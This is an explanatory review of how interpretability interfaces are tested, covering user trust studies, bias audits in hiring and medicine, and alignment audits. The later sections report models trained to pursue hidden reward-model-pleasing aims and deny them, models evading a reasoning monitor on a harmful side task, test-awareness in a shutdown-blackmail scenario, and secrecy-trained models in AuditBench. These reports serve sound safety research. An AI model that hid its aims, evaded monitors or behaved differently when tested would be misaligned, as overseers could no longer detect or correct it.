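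The finding that people misjudged 11 of 15 traits comes from ratings they made before seeing anything. They expected more empathy and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the internal scores indicated. Karny and colleagues see this as evidence that users need such a tool, but that depends on the scores being right. Each score measures how far the activation at the last token of the instructions lies along the trait's direction, as a share of the most extreme value the program obtained from instructions written to exaggerate the trait. A person who rates honesty at 8 out of 10 may have a very different maximum in mind, so part of the mismatch could come from the scales. The ratings did correlate with the scores for all 15 traits, which suggests people had a reasonable sense of which instructions would produce more of a trait.

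The scores are also less reliable for some traits than for others. Karny and colleagues tested them on instructions written to produce five levels of each trait. The intended level explained 73–90% of the variance in the scores for five traits, but only 34% for hallucination. Being factual is the opposite end of the hallucination scale and one of the 11 traits that people supposedly misjudged.

A more direct test would have had people predict the chatbot's behaviour again after seeing the display, then compared their predictions with what it did. Instead, participants reported how well they thought they could predict unintended behaviour, and the two groups' answers didn't differ significantly. The display's explanation utility is therefore unknown.

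People who saw the display found it helpful, rating it 5.98 out of 7, but the evidence that it raised their trust in the chatbot is fairly weak. They reported more trust at the end than those who didn't see it (5.60 compared with 5.13, p = 0.042). However, they had started with slightly more trust, and the change did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.437). The comparison of final trust was also one of ten on the questionnaire, and if ten independent tests have no real effects behind them, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will give a p-value below 0.05.

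Even a clear rise in trust would not by itself have been an improvement. Suppose that a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right. Without a display, a user accepts 40 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. With a display, the user accepts 55 of the right answers and 25 of the wrong ones. Trust has risen, from 50 accepted answers to 80. The number of correct decisions (right answers accepted plus wrong answers rejected) is 70 in both cases. But the user now accepts 25 wrong answers instead of 10, which could be much worse if errors do serious harm. Better-placed trust would mean accepting more right answers without accepting more wrong ones.

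People who saw the display wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their instructions, compared with 1.58 in the other group, and the finished chatbots had similar traits. The display may still affect how people design chatbots. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in the number of versions, calculated from the published averages, runs from about 0.4 fewer to 0.5 more per person, and 0.5 more would be an increase of nearly a third.

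With groups of this size, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. To show that two conditions are practically equal, researchers must choose beforehand a range of differences too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it. For the same reason, the comparison between PatchLens and Transformer Explainer doesn't establish that the two are equal.

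Karny and colleagues suggest a less pessimistic explanation for the lack of behavioural effects. The task may have been too easy, because most sensible instructions produce an acceptable emotional support chatbot. People had ten minutes to chat and revise, and several wanted more time. One participant who had asked for truth and honesty noticed that the display didn't give them priority, and the chatbot then presented false information. A task with more such problems would have been a fairer test.

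### The most an explanation could add

A disappointing result can mean that an explanation is bad, that people use it badly, or that there was little to gain. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) offers a way to distinguish these cases. The method starts from a decision with a score for each possible outcome, and calculates how well an ideal decision-maker would do with different information.

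In their medical example, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if it finds disease and 0 if it doesn't, and leaving it out scores 0.5. The calculation needs two numbers:

R₀ = the best average score from making the same choice for every patient

R_X = the best average score from using all the available information X about each patient

The difference R_X − R₀ is the most that better use of the information could add. Guo and colleagues used real hospital records to estimate it at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of R₀. If it had been close to zero, there would have been little point in testing any explanation on this decision.

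They then ask how much of this potential people already achieve without help. Let R_H be the average score that an ideal decision-maker could get by looking only at people's unaided decisions. An explanation can then add at most R_X − R_H. If R₀ is 0.70, R_X is 0.90 and R_H is 0.85 (invented numbers), an explanation that helps people score 0.03 above R_H has achieved more than half of the possible gain of 0.05.

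The last quantity, the actual effect on people, is their average score with the explanation minus their average score without it. It is calculated like explanation utility, but it counts the value of decisions instead of correct predictions. It can exceed the supposed maximum, R_X − R₀, if people score worse without the explanation than someone who always makes the same choice. Guo and colleagues regard that as a sign of a badly designed task, because just telling people how common each outcome is could have improved their scores.

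The framework implies that an ideal decision-maker who already has the input and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation calculated from those two things. Such an explanation can help real people only because they fail to use all the information they already have.

This argument assumes that the input and the prediction fully determine the explanation, which is true for a single fixed model. But an auditor may not know which of several possible models they are examining. Two models can give the same answer to a question while having different activations, so even an ideal auditor could learn something new from a display of those activations.

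Guo and colleagues applied the framework to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. The participants' unaided judgements captured only about a fifth of the potential gain. Heatmaps raised accuracy by 0.10 when they highlighted influential words and by 0.07 when they highlighted random words, and the confidence intervals of the two estimates overlap considerably.

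Much of the apparent benefit may therefore not come from what the heatmap showed. People might read more carefully when some words are highlighted, or they might follow the AI more readily when its output comes with anything that looks like an explanation. Following the AI more readily improves people's accuracy as long as the AI is better at the task than they are, but it is dangerous when the AI is wrong.

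In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained little that people's own judgements didn't already reflect, and accuracy changed by between −0.02 and 0.01. Guo and colleagues argue that researchers could have predicted this from a pilot without explanations. The result fits a meta-analysis they cite of 370 studies of AI-assisted human decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality.

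They also tried the framework on a small audit of two models, one trained on data that included toxic comments and the other on data without them. The task was to tell which was which from the most important sparse autoencoder features. An ideal decision-maker would get nearly all the available benefit from the top three features. A language model standing in for human auditors gained nothing from the top two, 0.02 from three and 0.04 from five, so it left most of the information unused. The audit is a useful demonstration of the calculation, but it isn't evidence about human auditors, because language models matched people poorly in Hong and Roth's study.

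### A protocol for testing an interface

Suppose a company has built a panel that shows whether a chatbot is recalling a fact or guessing. The panel has passed the checks against the model, and the company now wants to know whether it helps people decide which answers to verify.

**Baselines.** The company should randomly assign people to use the chatbot alone, the chatbot with the panel, or the chatbot with a panel that looks the same but shows readings from unrelated questions. The last group is the equivalent of the random heatmap. A fourth group could receive help that costs less to provide, such as the chatbot's written reasoning, since a panel that reads internals ought to help more than tools that don't. The company should also compare each group's score with that of a fixed rule, such as accepting every answer. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, someone following that rule makes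 80% correct decisions without reading the panel.

**Held-out cases.** People can practise on some questions, but the test should use others, including some on subjects that the panel's developers never looked at. The company should select the test questions by a rule it wrote down in advance, so that nobody can pick the ones on which the panel looks good. The questions should also vary in difficulty. If people get nearly everything right without help, as they may have with ELIA's questions, even a very good panel can't improve their scores much.

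Researchers should plant errors in some of the chatbot's answers to test whether the panel helps people find faults in the model. On other questions, they should falsify the panel itself, for example by marking a guess as recalled, to test whether people still check it against other evidence. The test also needs plenty of sound answers, because a person who flags everything will catch every planted error. If people flag 8 of 10 planted errors but also 6 of 10 sound answers, their catches come mostly from general suspicion.

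**Confidence against accuracy.** After each decision, people should state the probability p that it is correct. The researchers can then calculate

penalty = (p − o)²

where o is 1 if the decision was correct and 0 if it wasn't. A wrong decision made with 90% confidence costs 0.81, while one made with 60% confidence costs 0.36. This belongs to a family of scores that Guo and colleagues recommend for studying beliefs, because people get the best expected result by reporting what they really believe. The researchers should also compare average confidence with average accuracy in each group. A panel that raises confidence from 65% to 90% while accuracy stays near 63% has made people worse judges of their own decisions.

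The study would need about 350 people in each group to reliably detect an improvement from 60% to 70% if each person made one decision. It would need fewer people if each made many decisions, but the reduction would not be proportional because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

The participants should also resemble the intended users. Barez and colleagues point out that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but opaque to experts in another field, or the reverse. Professional auditors are scarce and expensive, so a study of a tool for them will usually need to collect many decisions from a few people, which makes its conclusions less certain for auditors in general.

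## Using an interface to find unfair treatment

Discrimination by a model can be too slight to notice in any one decision. Suppose a company's model recommends interviewing 53% of men and 50% of equally qualified women. A rejected woman can't tell that her gender played a part, and an auditor who compares ordinary samples of decisions needs about 4,300 from each group to detect the difference reliably. Discrimination in rare cases is even harder to find. If the model marks women down only when they have a career gap, and 1% of them do, lowering those women's interview rate by 30 percentage points lowers the overall rate for women by only 0.3 points.

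Looking inside the model may reveal a link between a trait and a decision even when the trait has only a tiny effect on aggregate results. An auditor who finds a feature for gender and sees that it lowers one applicant's score has evidence of a problem without collecting thousands of decisions. This is why Sharkey and colleagues expect access to internals to help auditors with rare but serious errors.

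### The steps of an audit

The auditor first chooses one decision, because a trait that is irrelevant to one decision may matter for another. For hiring, the usual starting measurement gives the model each résumé twice, with only the name changed, and compares how often it says yes:

gap = (share of yes answers with one group's names) − (share of yes answers with the other group's names)

Next, the auditor looks for features that represent the trait. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) trained a probe to predict patients' race from the sparse autoencoder features active on their hospital notes, only 4.3% of which mention race. In two Gemma-2 models, the most predictive feature responded to phrases such as "African American", and also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. The standard feature labels were unreliable for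 such notes. For example, a feature labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had a language model write new labels from clinical text.

The third step is to change the feature and see whether the decision changes. Ahsan and Wallace amplified the feature for Black patients and asked the models whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of yes answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Amplifying the matching feature for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. Race never appeared as a factor in the models' written reasoning.

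If the feature affects the decision, the auditor can set it to zero or to a neutral value. Finally, the auditor measures the outcomes for each group again, preferably on new cases, and checks that the model still performs its task.

### SHIFT: removing what a person judges irrelevant

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used SHIFT, a version of this procedure that doesn't require the auditor to name the trait in advance. Their classifier, built on the small language model Pythia-70M, classifies people as professors or nurses based on short biographies. They deliberately trained it on only male professors and female nurses, so it could get every training example right by detecting gender.

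An approximation based on integrated gradients picked out 67 features that contributed to the classifier's accuracy. The researchers looked at the texts that activated each feature and the tokens it promoted, and judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the task. Many of these promoted language associated with women, for example. They set the 55 features to zero, then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses:

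| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Correct in the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and retraining on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The middle column shows how often the classifier gave the answer that gender alone would predict, and 50% means its answers were unrelated to gender. The last column matters most for fairness. The original classifier was wrong about three quarters of the people in one of the four groups, which its overall accuracy of 61.9% doesn't show.

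Human judgement seems to have helped. When Marks and colleagues instead removed the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced data, overall accuracy was the same, but accuracy for the worst-served group was only 62.9%. They also tried SHIFT with neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

The result is impressive, but this was an easy case for an auditor. The model was tiny, the bias was extreme, and the people judging the features had planted the bias themselves. Someone who didn't know what was wrong might not have removed all of the same features.

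Attempts to automate SHIFT have gone less well. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses a probe instead of a person to choose which features to remove, then scores how much of the unwanted signal disappears. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that this score can fall as a sparse autoencoder is trained for longer, which would imply that training makes it worse. This happened for two of four autoencoders at the standard setting. Designers therefore can't rely on the automated score to choose a sparse autoencoder for an audit, though this doesn't undermine the original experiment.

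Another approach is to build the classifier from readable features. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues did this in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) for detectors of AI-written text, which schools use to flag essays. They kept only features whose descriptions predicted their activity well. On unfamiliar kinds of text, one version scored 95.3 and an ordinary neural detector scored 85.6, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On familiar text it did slightly worse than the ordinary detector (96.9 against 99.8). An auditor could check such a detector for features common in non-native speakers' writing, but would still have to count how often it wrongly flags their essays.

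### Hiring decisions in larger models

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied the procedure to a more realistic decision. They gave language models real résumés with names that suggested a race and gender, and asked whether to interview the candidates for information technology jobs. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

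When the prompt contained little more than the résumé, the instructions worked, and racial gaps were at most about two percentage points. The gaps grew when Karvonen and Marks added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6–9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed these gaps, but they returned when Karvonen and Marks told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

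Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's culture description made little difference, so they don't appear to be the main reason the gaps favoured these groups.

The models' written reasoning did not help detect any of this. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no case in which a model gave race or gender as a reason. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never acknowledged the signal.

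To correct the open models, they took the difference between the average activations for two groups and scaled it to get a direction u of length 1. They then changed each activation v as follows:

v′ = v − (uᵀv − b)u

Here b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. If the averages are 2 and 6, b is 4, and the edit moves every activation to 4 along that direction, whether it started at 1.5 or 6.5. Later steps can no longer use position along u to distinguish the groups. Karvonen and Marks made this edit at every token and in every layer, for both race and gender.

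The edit usually reduced the gaps to under one point, and always to under 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, a historically Black college. This is good evidence that the direction represents more than names, because the researchers derived it from separate artificial scenarios that contained no such clue.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. In settings without bias, it changed the overall acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. A simpler method, setting the directions to zero, made the Gemma-3 models stop giving valid answers.

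However, Karvonen and Marks found the bias by comparing outcomes, and used the model's internals only to correct it. The fairness argument claims that internals can reveal bias that outcomes don't show, and that they help correct it. The study therefore supports the second claim much more strongly than the first.

### Replications and a failure

Larger studies have since confirmed the direction of these biases. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others. An edit that covers only race and gender would presumably not correct the bias against disabled candidates.

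Wang and colleagues also compared the internals of Olmo-3-32B before and after alignment training, which adapts a model to human preferences. In the final layer, this training shifted the contribution of gender and race towards hiring (by 0.267 and 0.440) and that of disability against it (by 0.083). Averaged over all layers, however, even the contribution of disability shifted slightly towards hiring (by 0.049). The internal evidence from the later layers matches the penalty, but someone who looked only at the average might have expected a small advantage.

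Correcting medical decisions has proved harder. When Ahsan and Wallace asked a model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and removing the race feature reduced it to 46%. On more realistic tasks, such as assessing risk from a patient's notes, removing seven or nine race-related features changed the models' preference between yes and no by at most 2.9%, and had no effect on the racial gap in three of five tests. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five.

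Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be more spread out and entangled with clinical concepts in complex tasks. The method may also have contributed to the failure, because a handful of sparse autoencoder features can miss information that a direction computed from two groups would capture. Testing both methods on the same medical task would help distinguish between these explanations.

Instructions to ignore race and gender have their own problems. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two models' answers with the answers they gave when race and gender were missing from the prompt. Telling the models to ignore these traits reduced the bias only partly. Both still favoured Black people, and Qwen's bias in favour of women was numerically larger than without the instruction. Such instructions also made the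 answers less similar to those given when the information was missing. Deleting the information is better where possible, although a college affiliation can still reveal it.

### Representing a trait and using it

A model may represent an applicant's race without using it, so a probe that detects race with high accuracy is not evidence of discrimination. An intervention can test whether the model uses race, but the result depends on the size of the intervention.

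In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found a direction for expertise by contrasting sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences a beginner might write. Pushing Gemma-2-9B against this direction lowered its hiring rate from 78.4% to 52.7%. Candidates' positions along the direction differed by race and gender, but hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. They conclude that tests of behaviour can miss biases that might surface under other conditions.

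This is possible. Hiring gaps appeared once Karvonen and Marks added a company description, which shows that a change of context can reveal a bias. But the differences between groups may be too small to affect decisions, since steering can push activations much further than changing a name does. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the score can't be the main basis for that model's decisions.

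The outcome test was also fairly weak. It used 111 résumés, and if each produced one decision per group, the difference would be significant at the usual 5% level only if at least six decisions changed, all in the same direction. That is a gap of 5.4 percentage points, larger than many that other studies have found. A better test of whether the model uses the direction would give each candidate the other group's average score along it and count how many decisions change. The size of the intervention would then match the difference that the model represents between the groups.

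### Choosing a definition of fairness

Establishing that a model is unfair requires a definition of unfairness, and reasonable definitions conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women meet its requirements. A perfectly accurate model would select those 60 men and 40 women. It would treat all qualified applicants alike but violate demographic parity, which requires selecting men and women at equal rates. To satisfy parity, the model would have to reject qualified men or select unqualified women.

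Ahsan and Wallace reject parity as a goal for medicine, because some conditions are more common in some groups and ignoring this could harm patients. They object only to uses of race that are irrelevant to the task. For disabled job candidates, identical treatment may not be enough, because US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations, as Wang and colleagues point out. Some people would call the gaps in favour of Black candidates discrimination, while others might welcome them as a counterweight to human employers, who give equally qualified Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses in the experiments that Wang and colleagues cite.

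People have to settle these disagreements themselves, but an interface can show them the choices involved. For example, a feature for career gaps may carry relevant information about recent experience and also put women at a disadvantage. Someone using SHIFT must decide whether to keep it, and an auditor can later question that decision. The edit to hiring models also involves a choice, since it aims to give the same résumé the same answer regardless of the applicant's race or gender.

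### Testing outcomes without interpretation

The philosopher Krishnan argued in 2020 that tests of outcomes may be enough to find unfair treatment, without any interpretation of the model. In hiring, for example, an auditor can test whether applicants' names affect their chances by changing the names on résumés and comparing the decisions. Finding slight bias requires many résumés, but this is a smaller obstacle with a model than with human employers, because a program can submit thousands.

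Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, provide strong support for this view. Their program uses only inputs and outputs, and nobody has to tell it which biases to look for. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests attributes that might affect the decision. The program then writes two versions of many applications, with and without each attribute, and counts two kinds of changed decision:

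n₊ = cases accepted only with the attribute

n₋ = cases accepted only without it

If the attribute has no effect, the two counts should be about equal. The program tests whether they differ by more than chance would explain, correcting for the number of attributes tried. It reports a hidden bias if they differ by that much and the model's reasoning cites the attribute in no more than 30% of the changed cases.

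On the résumés that Karvonen and Marks had used, this method found gender bias in five of seven models and racial bias also in five, all in the same direction as before. The effects were smaller, at 3–5 points. It also found that QwQ-32B favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require Spanish. When Arcuschin and colleagues planted secret biases in a model through its instructions, the program detected 85% of them.

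Two replies to Krishnan remain fairly convincing. First, the program can find only biases that the language model suggests, while an auditor who browses the features behind a decision, as in SHIFT or with SAEfarer, may find one that nobody suspected. Second, an outcome test covers only the settings in which someone runs it. The bare hiring test would have cleared models that discriminated once the prompt named a company. But internal tests share this weakness to some extent, because activations also change with the prompt.

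| Question | Outcome test | Internal test |
|---|---|---|
| Do decisions differ between groups in this setting? | Yes, with enough cases | Can suggest where to look, but can't establish the gap |
| Does the model infer a trait that nobody stated? | Only if the inference changes an output | Yes, if a probe works on new cases |
| How does the trait affect the decision? | Partly, by changing one part of the input at a time | Yes, if interventions confirm the route |
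| Is there a bias that nobody thought of? | Only if a person or program suggests it | Sometimes, but finding none proves little |
| Did a correction work? | Yes, for the cases and groups tested | Can show what changed inside, but not the effect on people |
| Is the difference unfair? | Depends on the definition | Depends on the definition |

None of these studies used internals to find unfair decisions that a well-designed outcome test had missed. Researchers could compare the two approaches directly by planting a rare bias in a model, such as the penalty for women with career gaps, and giving two groups of auditors the same amount of time to find it. Both groups would have the model's inputs and outputs, but only one would also have an interface to its features.

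## Using an interface in a safety audit

Researchers have run experiments of this kind with planted aims instead of planted biases, as part of work on alignment audits, which investigate whether a model has hidden or unintended aims or behaviours. The case for using internals in an audit starts from a weakness of ordinary safety tests, which mostly check whether a model ever behaves badly. A model may behave well in a test because it behaves well everywhere, or because its training rewarded whatever scores well with evaluators. The outputs look the same in both cases, so scoring them more carefully won't reveal the difference.

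Reading the model's written reasoning helps, but it doesn't catch everything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, describes a test in which the model was instructed to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, another AI model that could read its reasoning. It succeeded in 16–17% of attempts. It also followed instructions about what to leave out of its reasoning better than any earlier Claude model except Claude Mythos Preview.

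Whatever makes a model act differently in a test must affect its computation somewhere, so someone who could read the activations might find it even if the model's text never mentions it. But an auditor still has to find and recognise it, preferably with less effort than asking the model more questions would take. To measure whether auditors can do this, researchers need models whose faults they already know.

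### A planted objective and four teams

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025) describes the first such test. The planted objective involved reward models, which imitate human judges by scoring a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about these errors through invented documents, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

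The researchers used the other five errors to test whether the model had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models or only 47 separate habits. Nothing connects the 52 behaviours except the claim that reward models like them, so a model with only the separate habits would not be expected to exploit the other five errors. The trained model did exploit errors it had not been trained to exploit, which is good evidence that it had learned the general aim. The researchers also trained it never to admit this.

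Four teams who didn't know how the model had been made then investigated it. After a period of open exploration, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed was the only one without access to a sample of the training data. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from which teams succeeded, because there were only four and their access to the model also varied.

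All three winning teams found the small part of the training data that described the reward models' errors. They could then read the list of errors or ask the model for it. One clue was that the model rated its own sycophancy 8.5 out of 10 when asked. Some auditors also found clues by prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer and letting it continue. When they began an answer with a supposedly private note about what not to mention, the model sometimes continued with a reference to reward models.

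The fastest successful audit used a sparse autoencoder and took one researcher 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI assistant with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. One feature responded to training documents about errors in reward models.

Anthropic also tried a simpler method, a search tool that ranked the training documents by how close their meaning was to the same sentence. It found the crucial documents equally well without looking at the model's internals. The 90-minute win is therefore weak evidence for sparse autoencoders, although at first it looked like they had read hidden knowledge straight from the model.

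A second experiment gives better evidence that features are useful. Suppose an auditor wants to know why a model included chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the training data for similar text only finds more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe represented reward models' errors, and switching these on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. The auditor still has to notice the odd recipe, though. The features were also easy to interpret because the researchers had trained the model on documents that explicitly described the errors, and there may be no such documents for a real fault.

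### Repeating the game with AI agents

People can play an auditing game only once because they then know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same game to an investigator agent, an AI system that carries out an audit by itself. It could chat with the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools. It won 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel runs, the success rate rose to 42%.

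If each of ten runs had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). Combining the runs would still be hard, because someone would have to pick out the right answer from among eight or nine wrong ones.

Interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning. However, Anthropic developed the agent on the same game it used for testing, so the results may be too favourable. The agent also struggled to keep track of long investigations in ways that a person wouldn't, so a tool that helps it might be more or less useful to a human auditor.

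Another agent from the same project found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. Its drawback is that a person must review the many suspicious transcripts it produces.

### Finding the motive without the training data

The most direct evidence that internals can reveal a hidden motive comes from a test Anthropic reported in May 2026. It tried natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in prose, on the same kind of target, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with one motive behind dozens of odd behaviours. This time the auditor had no access to the training data. It identified the motive 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

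Neither the NLA nor the sparse autoencoder used for comparison had been trained on the target's special documents, so the auditor seems to have learned about the motive from the target's activations. This is an important difference from 2025, when the tools worked by leading auditors to the data. But the auditor still misses the motive at least 85% of the time, so a single audit that finds nothing isn't enough to clear a model. Repeated audits might help.

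### Suspicions that the model doesn't write down

Anthropic also used NLAs to look for signs that Claude was treating a safety test as a test. In one simulation, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and learns something compromising about him or her. Claude often declines to use this for blackmail, which is only reassuring if it would do the same in a real situation. In some of these runs, Claude never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but the NLA's descriptions included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

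Such signs appeared 16% of the time in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions, such as deleting important files, while coding. They appeared on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

These figures had no planted answer to be checked against. Their main support is the low rate in real conversations, which shows that the NLA doesn't find suspicion everywhere. The same suspicion also sometimes appears openly in the reasoning of recent Claude models, so they plausibly represent it at other times without writing it down.

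Neither point rules out the possibility that the NLA recognised the benchmark and supplied the suspicion itself, since benchmark problems look different from ordinary requests. Comparing the NLA with a language model that reads only the text would show how much of the 26% could come from such guessing. An even better test would be to change the suspected representation and see whether the behaviour changes.

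### AuditBench

All the results from the auditing game concern one planted objective, so a tool could do well by luck. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader test, built from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or presenting faked solutions to impossible programming problems.

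Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from 40,000 invented documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all of them not to confess. The milder form of this secrecy training used examples of answers that gave nothing away, and the stronger form also used confessions as examples to avoid. They report that models taught from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before any secrecy training and about 2% after the stronger form.

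The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit counted as a success if another language model judged any of the ten correct. The agent audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits, far more than human teams could carry out.

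The scoring is lenient because the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A success means the right answer was on the list, but doesn't show that the agent knew which answer was right.

In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In text completion, it continues a raw piece of text outside the chat format. Both can reveal things the model has learned not to reveal as an assistant. The agent could use these tools and prefilling directly, or have a helper model write 20 or 100 varied prompts, run them all and return the results. Petri is a separate auditing agent whose transcripts the investigator could read.

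| Added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without assistance | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. Five tools used the models' internals: sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about activations in words. Their average effect depended on how the target had been trained:

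| Learned the behaviour from | Secrecy training | Average change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | +0.9 points |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

These changes almost cancel out. Steering towards honesty accounts for much of the losses, and the other four tools average roughly three points better than chat alone. That is still far less than the gain of at least 16 points from each assisted black-box tool.

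Even the gains on the models with milder secrecy training may be slightly overstated. Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted their tools on 12 of these 28 models and on none of the models with stronger training, so some settings may have suited the easier targets. Assisted text completion succeeded mostly on models taught from documents, where it reached 82.6% even after the stronger secrecy training. Asking a model to continue a document is an obvious way to recover what it learned from documents, but it might not so easily reveal an unwanted aim that arose in some other way.

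The targets that were hardest to audit had learned from conversations and received the stronger secrecy training. Nine of the twelve added tools made the agent worse on these targets, and the best one helped by only 2.1 points. Nobody knows which of the four kinds of target most resembles a future model with a real hidden aim, so choosing an auditing tool by its average score would be unwise.

One model, trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training, expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 audits by chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. With activation oracles, it succeeded in 14. The internals helped a lot here, but an auditor without access to them could have done at least as well using assisted prefilling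 or assisted text completion, each of which succeeded in 15. This model was one of the 12 used to adjust the tools.

The other behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treating everyone else normally. The agent rarely found it through chat alone, and none of the white-box tools helped. With assisted user sampling, the models produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the models treated people from different AI companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

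### Why good evidence can fail to help an auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a language model that knew the hidden behaviour judged whether each piece of a tool's output was strong evidence for it. Tools that did well in such tests often failed to improve the agent's results, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. Some gap is inevitable, since it is easier to recognise evidence for a known answer than to work out the answer. The researchers also identify three causes in the agent's behaviour, some of which a designer can do more about than others.

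Agents often neglect useful tools or use them poorly. In two thirds of the audits that offered unassisted text completion, the agent never used it. When agents had prefilling, they often started the model's answer with words the model would probably have written anyway. This is largely a matter of interface design. The assisted version of text completion gave the agent the same kind of access to the model but made it easy to run many varied prompts at once, and success rose from about 35% to 58%, the largest improvement in the study. Not all of this gain comes from a better interface, because the helper model also contributed extra computation and ideas.

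Among the white-box tools, the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle each returned readings from the same 50 general prompts, and the agent couldn't choose others. It therefore couldn't look at the features active during a suspicious answer, which is what worked in the omelette case. A behaviour that appears only in discussions of certain laws may leave little trace in a reply to a general question. *AuditBench* shows that a fixed report on a model's internals is less useful than a good way of questioning the model. It provides much less evidence about an interface that lets the auditor inspect any answer, and a fair comparison would include one.

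The next cause is noise from a tool, which can draw an agent away from methods that would have worked. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviours. Agents with the summaries found the model that withholds information to protect animals in 37 of 64 audits, compared with 60 of 64 for agents with chat alone. Steering models towards honesty often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, which the agents then investigated.

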